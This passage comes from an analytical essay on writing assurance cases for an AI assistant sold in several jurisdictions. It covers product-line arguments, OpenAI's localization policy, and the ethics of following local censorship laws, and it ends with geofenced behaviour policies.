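The same questions help when the company changes its plans. Suppose it decides, as OpenAI did, to turn the watermark on by default only for users in the EU. This breaks the core's first assumption. The EU module would then also depend on the location module, so a mistake about a user's location could leave text unmarked. The company can see from the contract that the change reopens the EU case, even though the sales team might think it affects only the US.

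Software could do some of this checking. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes machine-readable safety assertions, each of which records a property, a measurement, its value, a description, the evidence and the context in which the assertion holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the model or dataset, so a program can detect a replacement. Rules specify how to combine assertions. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Zhao built a prototype and, in one case study, used it to block non-compliant releases of a system that looks up documents before answering.

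The context field could easily hold a jurisdiction and a date. A program could then warn the company that a test result belongs to model version 3, or that a legal context expired last week. It could not determine whether "appropriate and necessary" is a stricter standard than "predicts performance". A lawyer has to make that comparison, and the result belongs in the written justification.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January 2026, calls for template components that companies can activate and customise for particular jurisdictions, but leaves this to future work. It says the work will be hard because regulators have different philosophies and accept different standards of evidence, and because legal requirements are difficult to turn into claims that an auditor can check. A limited search found no published assurance case that covers one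 AI system under EU, US and Chinese rules together. The aviation and ferry projects support the method for dividing up a technical argument, but there is no comparable experience with conflicting norms.

### OpenAI's localization policy

The nearest industrial counterpart, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), is a policy rather than an assurance case. It explains how the company intends to adapt its models for particular countries. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum.

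OpenAI sets minimum limits that apply wherever it deploys its models, including in national projects with governments. It promises not to let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

Other limits apply to products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it has to explain in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

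For the question about June 1989, this policy would allow a disclosed omission but not the official Chinese account. It is stricter than obeying local law without disclosing what was left out, because users who don't know an answer is incomplete have no reason to look elsewhere. However, the two promises are in some tension. Leaving out the number of deaths changes the substance of an answer about a massacre, even if a notice says that the law required the omission. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it has not had to apply its policy to this case.

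To turn the policy into an assurance case, OpenAI would have to add arguments and evidence. "Localization does not change the balance of facts" could be a goal in a common floor module. The evidence might come from asking the Estonian and standard versions the same few thousand questions and having historians compare the answers. The claim "Users learn of every legal omission" would need a test using questions whose correct omissions are known in advance. The policy contains no such results, so its promises still need support.

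### How much of the core remains shared

The modular view depends on a core argument that holds for every variant, which the Chinese standard makes hard to guarantee. If the standard model fails the content test, the company has to change the instructions or retrain the model for China. But the stated context for the core's evidence is "model version 4 with its standard instructions". That statement can be consistent with everything in the China module and still not cover the assistant that people in China use.

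New instructions are easier to handle than retraining. The company can rerun the core's tests with the Chinese instructions in place, and if the results for medical questions and rankings hardly change, it can widen the context and keep the shared claims. Retraining can affect answers that have nothing to do with politics, so the company would need new test results for almost every claim about behaviour. It could still reuse its requirements, test methods and reasoning in the China module, but that module would be close to a complete assurance case for a separate system.

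## The view that each market needs its own system and its own case

A company that retrained its assistant for China would end up with a separate system there, largely as a side effect. Supporters of separation would deliberately build a separate system for every market. The EU, US and Chinese assistants would each have their own model, instructions, filters and servers, and the company would make the case for each one without relying on claims about the others.

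### What the company gains

Two modules can belong to one case only if their contexts can both be true, so the people writing them have to specify which country's rule each context describes. A stand-alone Chinese case can simply describe Chinese rules, because it contains no US context to reconcile with them.

Separate systems also make two of the modular case's claims much easier to support. Engineers who retrain the Chinese model can't accidentally change the answers users get in Paris, because the two assistants share no weights (the numbers a model learns in training). And if each assistant has its own app and accounts, no software has to guess a user's location before choosing a policy. A French user on holiday in Florida keeps the assistant she signed up for at home, but the company still has to work out whether US rules cover her.

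Separate systems also simplify registration, because each authority has one specific system to examine, with one version history and one operator. A provider in China files a particular service with the authorities, and once the EU's high-risk duties start, the provider of a recruitment system will have to enter it in an EU database. However, neither procedure requires the company to use different weights in other countries.

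A stand-alone case gives the regulator the complete argument in one place. In the modular case, an EU official checking a claim about rankings might have to read the EU module, a contract, the core argument and the common floor. With separate systems, if a US federal agency asked what the company had changed to comply with another government, the company could answer that it had changed nothing in the US system.

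### What companies actually separate

A company can give each market its own weights, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), filters, hosting or legal entity to run the service, but few companies separate all of these.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials said it was for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the country.

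Each market's system would be a separately fine-tuned version of a shared base model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts a finished model for local markets because retraining would be prohibitively expensive. So each time OpenAI replaced the base model, it would have to adapt and test each market's version again.

The status of the UAE version in late 2026 is unclear, because a limited search found no announcement that OpenAI had launched or cancelled it. On 2 November, Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed several agreements, including one for a system that helps officials check permit applications against government rules. The system uses OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reports that Inception42,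 a G42 subsidiary, also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Neither report mentions a version tuned to the country's politics. An OpenAI policy lead also didn't mention one when describing the partnership to the state news agency two days later, in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026).

OpenAI already sells local hosting in the UAE, where eligible business and education customers can have ChatGPT's model computing done inside the country. OpenAI does not describe this as changing the political content of the answers. The separation is also incomplete, since authentication, routing and analytics may still take place abroad.

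ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has gone further. Its assistant in China, Doubao, runs on ByteDance's own models. In early 2024 the company confirmed to *Forbes* that Cici, its assistant for users abroad, used OpenAI's GPT models through a Microsoft licence, so the two assistants then had different weights from different developers. MiniMax, another Chinese company, separates its products less. It offers the companion chatbot Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, but uses its own models for both.

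| Example | Weights | Fine-tuning | Filters | Hosting | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with UAE hosting | Shared | No separate version announced | No separate version announced | Model computing in the UAE, some other processing abroad | OpenAI |
| Reported UAE version of ChatGPT | Shared base | Separate | Possibly separate | Not announced | OpenAI, working with G42 |
| Doubao and Cici in early 2024 | Separate | Separate | Not public | Separate for the models | Different ByteDance subsidiaries |

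Only the ByteDance arrangement comes close to the separation that supporters want. Testing Doubao would have revealed almost nothing about Cici, so each would have needed its own evidence. For the reported UAE version, OpenAI could reuse some test results from the base model, but it would have to show that they still held after tuning. A separate case for that version would still depend on facts about the shared model.

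### Cost and drift

The main objection to separation is the expense of writing, testing and reviewing everything several times. Separate systems and cases can also come to differ for reasons unrelated to law. Suppose the company starts with three nearly identical cases, and the EU team then discovers that the assistant marks applicants down for breaks in employment. The team corrects the EU system and its case. If nobody tells the US team, the US system keeps marking applicants down for those breaks, and the US case still includes the claim that every criterion predicts performance.

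Regional versions can fall behind even when a company intends to keep them up to date. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 for customers with UAE hosting, and it gave no such limit for any other region. OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by the end of October, and it offered the GPT-5.6 family there by late November. Some features were still missing, including improved memory and workspace agents. An assurance case for ChatGPT in another region would therefore have described a different product from the one UAE customers were using.

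Whether it is practical to write a separate safety case for each variant depends on the number of variants. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2019) point out in *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* that aerospace companies can do this because they have few configurations. Carmakers can have hundreds of thousands, which makes separate cases impossible. A company with one assistant in three markets is closer to the aerospace companies in this respect.

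But the number of cases may grow. Suppose the company expands to 12 markets, counting the EU as one, and offers five optional functions: ranking applicants, generating images, voice, web search and memory. Each function can be on or off, so each market has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the assistant. Across all markets, that makes 12 × 32 = 384 possible cases.

### One annotated argument

Engineers who make families of similar products, called product lines, would advise the company to keep one master argument, label the parts that apply only in some markets, and use software to generate each market's case from it. Each regulator would still receive a complete document about one system, and a correction to the master argument would reach every case that needs it.

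Each label is a presence condition, a Boolean expression that specifies the variants in which an element appears. "China AND images" means the element belongs in a case only if the market is China and image generation is on. An element labelled "true" appears in every case. The table shows part of an annotated argument for the assistant.

| Element | Presence condition | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
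| Goal: "The assistant answers general questions accurately" | true | 384 |
| Goal: "Every ranking criterion predicts performance in the job" | ranking | 192 |
| Evidence: results of the Chinese content test | China | 32 |
| Goal: "Generated images carry a visible label" | China AND images | 16 |
| Context: the start date of the EU's high-risk duties | EU AND ranking | 16 |

The company also needs a feature model, which specifies which combinations of labels are valid. Twelve market labels and five function labels give 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, but most make no sense, such as a system for both Japan and Brazil. Requiring exactly one market label reduces them to 384.

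Generating a case is called projection, or derivation. The software takes a valid combination and deletes every element whose presence condition is false. For China with images on and ranking off, it keeps the goal about accurate answers, the content test and the visible label, and deletes the two elements about ranking. If no presence condition in the argument mentions voice, web search or memory, the 384 variants produce at most 12 × 2² = 48 different documents.

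### Checking all the cases at once

Generating 384 cases would save little work if somebody then had to check each one. Lifting avoids this by turning a check for a single case into one that works directly on the annotated argument.

Write *x* for the annotated argument, *c* for a valid combination and *x*|*c* for the case that projection produces. Let *f* be a check on one case, such as listing the goals that have no evidence. A lifted version of the check, *f*↑, is correct if, for every valid *c*,

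*f*↑(*x*)|*c* = *f*(*x*|*c*)

Checking the whole argument and then selecting one variant's result must give the same answer as generating that variant's case and checking it alone.

Take the goal "Every ranking criterion predicts performance in the job", which appears whenever ranking is on. Suppose the company's only evidence is a set of validation studies of applicants in the EU and the United States. Their presence condition is "ranking AND (EU OR US)". The goal is then present without evidence under the condition

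ranking AND NOT (EU OR US)

This one line covers 160 cases, 16 versions for each of ten markets. One way to test it is to generate the case for Brazil with only ranking switched on. That case contains the goal but no study, so checking it alone reveals the same gap.

### What the published studies proved

Nešić and colleagues applied the idea to the fuel display in vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish truck manufacturer. The display must match the level in the tank within some tolerance. If it shows too much fuel, a heavily loaded truck can run out in traffic, and its engine and power steering stop working.

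Their method starts with an assume-guarantee contract for each component. They add presence conditions to the components and contracts, then convert the result by fixed rules into a GSN argument about the whole product line. The underlying theorem has three main conditions: each basic component satisfies its contract, something in the design meets every assumption without circularity, and each link between two specifications is logically valid. If these hold, the complete system satisfies its own contract. Engineers therefore have to verify the components but not every vehicle that can be built from them. The example is a simplified production system, so it shows that the method can describe real engineering but not that it works for a whole truck.

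The method would be harder to use for a language model. A truck's fuel sensor and its display are separate parts, so an engineer can test each against its contract, but a language model uses the same weights to answer medical and political questions. Labelling parts of the model by country is also much harder than labelling parts of the argument. Software can delete an instruction or filter labelled "China", but it can't remove the effect of a Chinese training document from a finished model.

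Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, extended lifting to assurance arguments in general. Their method lifts both the analyses that produce evidence and the templates that engineers use to break down claims. They formalised it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved, among other results, that an annotated argument passes the lifted test for being deductive if and only if every case generated from it is deductive. An argument is deductive if, at every step, the truth of the supporting claims guarantees the claim above them.

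Another result applies to templates that engineers have proved give a sound argument for one product whenever some precondition holds. If they lift such a template correctly and show that the precondition holds for all the relevant variants, the lifted template gives a sound argument for all of them. A common precondition is completeness. For example, an argument that divides "every alarm" into particular alarms is sound only if it leaves none out.

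Murphy and colleagues tried the method on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Their model had six optional features and 36 valid configurations. The top goal was that, once an alarm sounds, the pump gives no further dose until somebody clears the alarm. A lifted search found the alarm states across the whole product line, and the tool created a goal for each, labelled with the feature that causes it. A model checker then explored the possible behaviour of all the pumps that monitor the infusion rate. It found no violation of the property for dose-rate alarms, so the result covers every pump with that feature.

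The second tool is weaker than the equation for lifting requires, because after a failure it may report only one of the faulty variants. Murphy and colleagues proved that arguments can still safely use its successes. They also acknowledge that the pump case is partial and narrow, and that they designed it themselves to demonstrate the method. Some of its goals still lacked evidence. A patient team might also have managed without lifting, since there were only 36 configurations, so the study is better evidence of whether the method works than of how much labour it saves.

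The proofs apply to claims that somebody has translated into formal logic. "No dose while the alarm is active" translates well, but "Affected people could not reasonably reject this system" does not, and the company's reasons for believing the second claim will rarely guarantee that it is true. The company can use presence conditions and projection for that part of the argument, but shouldn't expect a proof that the cases are sound.

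A product line also changes after engineers have written its case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) adds an analysis that identifies which parts of an annotated case a change may have made out of date. As before, the analysis is correct if analysing the whole product line and then selecting one product gives the same result as analysing that product alone. The paper extends the infusion pump study to include changes to the pumps. The method deals with changes to models of the product, so the company would have to record the law as part of the case to use the method for new legislation.

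### Tracing the delay to the EU's high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus, for example, postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment systems to December 2027. Suppose the company had finished its annotated argument in June 2026, a month before the change. The table traces the change through the elements it would most likely affect.

| Element | Presence condition | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
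| Context: "The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026" | EU AND ranking | Correct the date |
| Context: "A system already on the market by the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly" | EU AND ranking | Review; a later start date lets more systems qualify |
| Goal: "The assistant meets the high-risk duties in force" | EU AND ranking | Review; until December 2027 the goal is true only because no such duties apply |
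| Goal: "Employers can use the ranking lawfully under EU equality law" | EU AND ranking | Keep; the delay does not affect equality law |
| Goal: "The company checks the ranking for bias" | ranking | Keep, but read its justification |
| Evidence: bias test from June 2026 | ranking | Keep for now; it will be almost 18 months old when the duties start |
| Goal: "The assistant answers general questions accurately" | true | Keep |

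The elements that need correction or review all carry the label "EU AND ranking". This label fixes the market and one function, while each of the other four functions can be on or off, so it covers 2⁴ = 16 of the 384 cases. The company can leave the other 368 alone if the labels are right and nothing outside the EU elements depends on the old date.

Because of that second condition, a reviewer should read the justification for the bias checks, which apply in every market that has ranking. If the justification is "because EU law requires this from August 2026", the delay removes the stated reason from 192 cases, including the one for the rejected applicant in Texas. The company should keep the checks and replace the reason with an ethical one, such as that ranking people with an unchecked tool is unfair. A reviewer therefore has to follow the links between elements as well as search for a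 label.

The review also has to cover any argument or evidence under the goal about the high-risk duties, because the new date may affect it. For example, a plan to finish the technical documentation by August 2026 may now have a different deadline. If the revised goal still supports the claim above it, the review doesn't need to go any higher.

The Omnibus replaced the old article on data for bias testing with Article 4a. A search for the postponed date would miss a context that still cites the old article. The company would find that citation only if someone who can read both the regulation and the case checked the whole regulation against the case.

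### What generation can't supply

Software can produce all 384 documents in seconds, but 160 of them will still lack evidence that the rankings predict performance. Somebody has to study applicants in those ten markets, or the company has to argue that the European and American results apply there.

A wrong label can hide the gap. If an author labels the validation studies "ranking" instead of "ranking AND (EU OR US)", the lifted check finds nothing missing, and all 160 cases will cite studies that never included their applicants. The check is still working correctly, because it only compares labels and doesn't test whether they are true. The company therefore needs someone to review the labels against the evidence.

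Projection can also hide a disagreement about norms. An author can label the contradictory German and American statements about the Holocaust denial leaflet each with its own market. Every generated case is then consistent, because no valid variant contains both markets. But two rule sets can apply to the same decision, as with the American applicant to the Paris office. The rule "exactly one market" excludes that situation from the product line. If the company changes the rule to allow it, the conflicting contexts can appear in one case again.

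The common floor's ban on false accounts is not specific to any market, so its label is "true" and it appears in all 384 cases, including the 32 for China. If Chinese authorities insist on the official account of June 1989, those 32 cases fail. Changing the label to "NOT China" would remove the inconsistency, but the company would still have to explain why it owes people in China less than people elsewhere.

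## Whether obeying local law makes a system ethically acceptable

If the company promised people in China less than people elsewhere and cited Chinese law as the reason, it would be assuming that obeying a country's law makes a system ethically acceptable there. If that is true, a jurisdiction module needs little more than a legal opinion, and the common floor is unnecessary.

To test this assumption, suppose the company is considering a fourth market, where the law forbids AI services to give information that reflects badly on the state's treatment of an ethnic minority. A student from the minority asks the assistant, "When did the last school that taught in our language close, and why?" The government closed the school in 1998 and jailed two teachers who kept teaching at home. To obey the law, the assistant would have to withhold this from the student, although people in Paris and Chicago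 can lawfully read about it.

### Lawful, accepted and acceptable

A module for this market might claim that the assistant is lawful there, that people accept it, or that using it is morally acceptable. A lawyer can support the legal claim, and a survey can support the claim about acceptance. The company's top goal is the moral claim, which doesn't follow from either of the others.

Laws can require serious wrongs. In apartheid South Africa, the law reserved certain jobs for white workers, so software that ranked applicants for those jobs would have had to exclude everyone else to comply with the law. Most South Africans rejected these laws, which shows that people may also not accept a system that is lawful.

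High overall acceptance can also hide a minority's disapproval. Suppose a survey in the fourth market finds that 80% of people approve of the assistant. If the minority makes up 6% of the population, 85% approval among everyone else would produce that figure (0.94 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80), even if nobody in the minority approves. Some of the approval may also come from people who have never heard of the school and so can't object when an answer leaves it out.

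The assistant could therefore be lawful and widely accepted while the student still had a strong complaint. Under Porter and colleagues' test, one reasonable objection from an affected person defeats the top claim.

Law and public opinion still matter to the argument. If people can vote on a law and protest against it, their support is some evidence that its terms are fair. Breaking even a bad law may put the company's local staff at risk. But the module must include a justification for how much these facts count, and moral theories differ on that.

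### Moral relativism

A relativist might say that the student's complaint relies on a standard her society doesn't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism holds that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgement depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group.

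Local norms could settle whether a system is ethically acceptable only if metaethical relativism is true. On this view, moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of a particular group. Evidence of moral disagreement doesn't establish relativism, since one side may be mistaken. Relativists usually add that no rational method could resolve some of the most basic disagreements.

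Even if metaethical relativism is true, it may not help the company. Under agent relativism, the relevant standards are those of whoever acts. Here that is the company, whose managers may think it wrong to conceal the closure. Under appraiser relativism, the more common version, the relevant standards are those of whoever makes the judgement. An assessor in Germany could then correctly call the omission wrong while an official in the fourth market correctly called it right. The standards of the country where the customer lives do not automatically apply under either version.

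The company would also have to decide which group's standards to apply. The minority has its own traditions and convictions, and relativism gives no reason to prefer the national majority's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think relativism doesn't imply that outsiders should tolerate practices they dislike, although people often draw that conclusion. It treats tolerance as a separate claim about how to behave. Even if outsiders should tolerate the government's censorship, that would only mean not interfering with it, and the company would be going further by doing some of the censoring itself.

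Some relativists also limit which moralities can be true. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues that moralities have functions, such as promoting and regulating cooperation, and that a "bounded plurality" of moralities fulfils them. On this view, several moralities can be true, but a society's approval isn't enough to make something right. The company would have to ask whether silence about the school helps the two communities to cooperate. The government might say that silence keeps old grievances from resurfacing, and the student might answer that it causes further resentment.

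### Universalism

Universalists, whom philosophers often call moral objectivists, believe that local approval cannot make the omission right. They think moral judgements are usually true or false for everyone, and that any reasonable, well-informed person can sometimes have good evidence for them.

A universalist can accept that the assistant behaves differently in different countries. Suppose mobs in one country have attacked a minority, and the law there forbids the assistant to tell strangers which villages members of that minority live in. Withholding that information could be right there and pointless in a country without such attacks. The principle that one shouldn't help people commit violence is the same in both places. A universalist can therefore accept jurisdiction modules full of local facts, but not a module whose only justification for a behaviour is that local law requires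 it.

Managers can mistake the customs of their own country for universal truths. In *Values in Tension*, Donaldson (1996) asked what managers abroad should do about business practices that seem unethical. He rejected both following local custom and applying home standards everywhere, and argued for a position between the two.

### Hypernorms

The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed this middle position into integrative social contracts theory. Communities such as companies, industries and nations have their own understandings, often unspoken, about how to behave. In *Precis for Ties that Bind* (2000), Donaldson and Dunfee add a universal contract that overrides these local understandings. It is a hypothetical contract, made up of the terms that all rational people would accept. They argue that rational people would leave each community some "moral free space"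 to set its own norms, within limits known as hypernorms.

A local norm is binding only if it is authentic and compatible with every hypernorm. A norm is authentic if most members of the community follow it and members are free to object or leave.

The rule requiring silence about the school probably fails the authenticity test. If the state also punishes members of the minority for describing how it treated them, they can't object freely. The company could then reject the rule without settling any question about universal values.

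But suppose the law restricts only AI services, and the minority can campaign against it. The company then needs a hypernorm, perhaps "Nobody may conceal from a minority how the state has treated it". *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* (Scherer, 2015) lists the 11 types of evidence that Donaldson and Dunfee accept for a hypernorm, including a widespread consensus, the precepts of major religions and the laws of many countries. They also accept three types of counterevidence, including that applying the supposed hypernorm would violate a widely recognised human right.

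The evidence for this hypernorm would be mixed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to seek and receive information, but many countries restrict information to protect security or public order. Scherer objects that the theory has no method for weighing such evidence. He also finds that Donaldson and Dunfee's own examples involve a great deal of personal judgement. For instance, they declined to apply truth-telling as a hypernorm to market researchers who hide that a company hired them. A company that wanted to use the theory to defend its ban on false accounts would have to explain why its case differs from that of the market researchers.

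A list of hypernorms can also be too short. In *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, Mayer and Cava (1995) found that an early version of the theory had no hypernorm against even the most blatant sex discrimination in countries whose norms tolerated it. Donaldson and Dunfee discussed gender discrimination in their later book, but Scherer still found it unclear when and why they gave international standards priority over local law.

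### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It hears complaints against the 46 states party to the European Convention on Human Rights and allows their authorities some latitude, called a margin of appreciation, to decide which restrictions on rights their societies need.

In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights considered the conviction of a British publisher over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. Although the book circulated freely in many other European countries, the Court found no violation of freedom of expression, because European countries had no uniform conception of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge what was necessary. The Court kept the final say on whether those authorities had gone too far.

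The margin tends to be wide where European states disagree about a moral question, and narrow for restrictions on political debate or on important aspects of a person's identity. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), the Court ruled against laws that banned promoting "non-traditional sexual relations" to minors. Russia argued that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality. The Court answered that a minority's rights can't depend on whether the majority accepts it.

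The student's question is closer to *Bayev* than to *Handyside* because it is about a minority and how the state treated that minority. The Court would probably reject the law against answering the question, but might well uphold a narrow ban on revealing where threatened people live.

An assurance case can borrow the Court's questions about whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. But the Court grants the margin to states, so a company can't claim it. *Handyside* established that Britain was allowed to act against the book, though neighbouring states were equally free not to. Such a judgment is evidence that a restriction is within legal limits, but weaker evidence that a company is right to enforce it.

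### What the United Nations asks of companies

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard of conduct for companies that applies "over and above" compliance with national law, though they create no new obligations in international law. Under this standard, a company should at a minimum respect the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and two later covenants) and the International Labour Organization's principles on fundamental rights at work.

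These principles count a company's omissions among its activities, so the company could not excuse itself by saying that it only kept quiet about the school. It also could not offset a failure to respect rights with good works elsewhere, so thousands of useful medical answers would not make up for the one it withheld from the student.

Under Principle 23, a company facing a conflict between local law and human rights should comply with the law but "seek ways to honour" the principles behind the rights. If local conditions make full respect impossible, it should respect the rights as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) recommends steps such as interpreting the law narrowly and using grievance mechanisms to learn how people are affected. In the fourth market, the company could argue that the date of a school's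 closure shows nobody in a bad light. The assistant would then answer "1998" and withhold only the reason for the closure.

A company that has not entered a country can stay out, so it is debatable whether respecting rights there is ever "impossible". The United Nations recommends assessing the effects on human rights before entering a market and consulting the people affected, or independent experts if that can't be done. A company that causes harm itself should take the necessary steps to stop, and here the company's own product would withhold the answer. Together, these principles weigh against launching the assistant with the restriction, although none of them is explicit on this point.

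### The top claim and the option of leaving

The company has to word its top claim differently depending on which position it takes.

| Position | What the module's top claim has to say | Whether the argument must consider leaving or staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | "Using the assistant here is acceptable by the standards of group G", with a reason for choosing G | Only if G's standards require it |
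| Universalism | "Using the assistant here is morally acceptable, given local conditions" | Yes, because operating there may be wrong |
| Integrative social contracts theory | "Every local norm that the assistant follows is authentic and compatible with all hypernorms" | Yes, if the law requires the company to violate a hypernorm |
| Margin of appreciation | "Every restriction has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, allowing for local judgement" | The doctrine gives no answer, since it governs states |
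| UN Guiding Principles | "The company respects human rights here as fully as it can, and can demonstrate its efforts" | Yes, by implication |

If the argument compares only ways of operating in the country, it assumes that the company should operate there. The module therefore needs a goal that compares launching the assistant with staying out of the country.

If the company stayed out, people would lose the assistant's useful answers, as in China, and the student might switch to a local product that tells her the school closed for lack of pupils. The ban on offsetting still lets the company count these losses as evidence that withdrawal would harm people, but not as evidence that the omission is harmless. The United Nations similarly advises a company that lacks the leverage to stop a partner's abuses to consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm to human rights that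 this would cause.

The timing also matters, because nobody depends on the assistant before launch, but after five years some people will have built their work around it. The company could also stay and answer the question illegally, but that would breach the first part of Principle 23, and local employees might go to prison for a decision that managers made abroad.

### Who may write a common floor

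If local law doesn't settle what is acceptable, the company needs some other standard, such as the common floor. Perhaps the strongest objection to the floor is that a few managers in one country would write it for everyone. People in the fourth market didn't elect those managers and can't remove them. The requirements the managers call universal may only be what educated people in their own city believe.

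The company could answer that it took its minimum standards from international human rights texts. No state voted against the Universal Declaration in 1948, although eight abstained, and the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang was one of its main drafters. But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Scherer similarly objects that Donaldson and Dunfee's types of evidence are likely to reflect ideology and differences in power.

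Later agreements provide only part of a minimum ethical standard. China has signed but not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, while the United States has ratified it but not the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The texts are also too general to provide the whole standard. They prohibit discrimination, but they don't give a rejected applicant the right to ask a person to review a ranking.

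Another answer is to let the people affected help set the floor. Scherer draws on discourse ethics, a school of philosophy associated with Jürgen Habermas, which holds that norms must be justified through argument among the people they affect. Donaldson later conceded that he and Dunfee had said little about such participation. Participation can work on a large scale. The International Organization for Standardization spent five years negotiating ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, with governments, companies, unions, consumer groups and campaigners. But the student may not be able to criticise the law safely at a public meeting, so the company might have to rely on exiles and independent experts, who may not share her priorities.

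The company can also point out that the floor restricts only its own conduct. Refusing to give a false account of the school doesn't stop the government from publishing one or a competitor from repeating it, just as an employee who won't lie doesn't force colleagues to be honest. This reply works well for the ban on false accounts but less well for human review, which would make local employers do extra work. It would weaken further if the assistant became the main source of information in the country.

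Dropping the floor wouldn't make the decision more democratic for the minority either. The government that closed the school would then decide what the student may learn about it, and she may have had no more say in that law than in the company's policy. The objection is a good reason to keep the floor short, justify each item and consult widely, but not to replace the floor with local law.

### Why disclosure is only a partial remedy

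The company's minimum standard requires the assistant to tell users when the law makes it leave something out, as OpenAI promises to do. The assistant might tell the student, "The school closed in 1998. The law here prevents me from explaining why." She then knows to ask her grandmother or search elsewhere.

A notice only keeps the system from misleading her about how much it has told her. She still doesn't learn about the teachers, and she may have no other way to find out if the government also blocks foreign websites and her relatives are afraid to talk. She is also still treated unequally, because a student from the majority can ask why his own village school closed and get a full answer.

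The notice can itself endanger users, because if the assistant records each notice, the authorities may demand the resulting list of people who asked forbidden questions. The United Nations warns that a company's communications about human rights should not put affected people at risk. The company would have to show the notice without keeping a record that identifies the user, which local law might not allow.

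In the assurance case, evidence that the notices work supports the goal "The assistant does not mislead users about omissions", but the goal "Withholding this information is acceptable" needs a separate argument. For the villages, the company could argue that withholding the information protects the people who live there. For the school, its best argument may be that the student is better off with an incomplete assistant than with none. The company should ask people from the minority whether they agree.

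## Whether behaviour can be confined to one jurisdiction

If the company launched its assistant in the fourth market and withheld the story of the school from users there, people everywhere else could reasonably expect the assistant to still tell it in full. A student in Paris whose parents left that country should get the full answer. The company would need a geofenced behaviour policy, a rule that applies only to users or deployments assigned to a given territory.

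The modular case has separate modules for location and non-interference because a policy meant for one jurisdiction can fail in two ways. The software may misidentify the user's country. Even when every location is correct, a model that has learned a restriction for one market may apply it in all of them.

### From a location to an answer

A geofenced policy works in five steps, and the assurance case needs a claim about each. The percentages are invented.

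| Step | What happens | Claim the case must support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign a location | Software compares the account's country, the network address and any employer's contract | "At least 98% of requests go to the right jurisdiction" |
| 2. Choose the policy | Software looks up the current policy for that place and that use | "Each place has one current policy for each use, and requests without a reliable location get the default" |
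| 3. Apply the policy | Instructions, filters or a different model change the answer | "The assistant follows the policy in at least 99% of the cases where it matters, and the policy changes nothing else" |
| 4. Tell the user | A notice names the country whose law changed the answer | "Every affected user sees the notice" |
| 5. Log the decision | The company records the location, the policy version and the outcome | "The company can find mistakes without keeping a list of who asked what" |

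In its claim about location, the AI company has to specify which location counts. For a question about history, the user's location usually counts. For a ranking of job applicants, the job's location matters more, and a second rule set may also apply. A network address shows only roughly where a connection joins the internet. If an American employer routes all its staff's traffic through its head office in Chicago, a recruiter in Munich appears to be in Chicago. The AI company should therefore give the employer's contract priority over the network address.

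Some requests will have no reliable location, for example because a cloud provider passes them on without one. Where rules differ only in strictness, the default can combine them, so an unlocated answer carries both the European and the Chinese marks. The rules can't be combined this way for the question about June 1989 if the company also sells to US federal agencies. The assistant could ask the user which country they are in and, if it gets no answer, refuse the few questions on which the policies conflict and explain why. Using the most restrictive policy for every unlocated request would be simpler, but it would apply the strictest country's censorship rules to everyone whose location is unclear.

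The company can apply a policy by adding local instructions, which the model reads before the user's question, or by filtering questions before they reach the model or answers afterwards. It can also fine-tune the model for a region or send the request to a different model. Instructions and filters are easy to switch off for other markets, but a model may ignore an instruction, and a filter may catch harmless questions that share a word with forbidden ones. Fine-tuning usually changes behaviour more thoroughly, but its side effects are harder to predict. The Chinese standard limits the choice because it applies its 90% threshold to the model's answers before any filtering.

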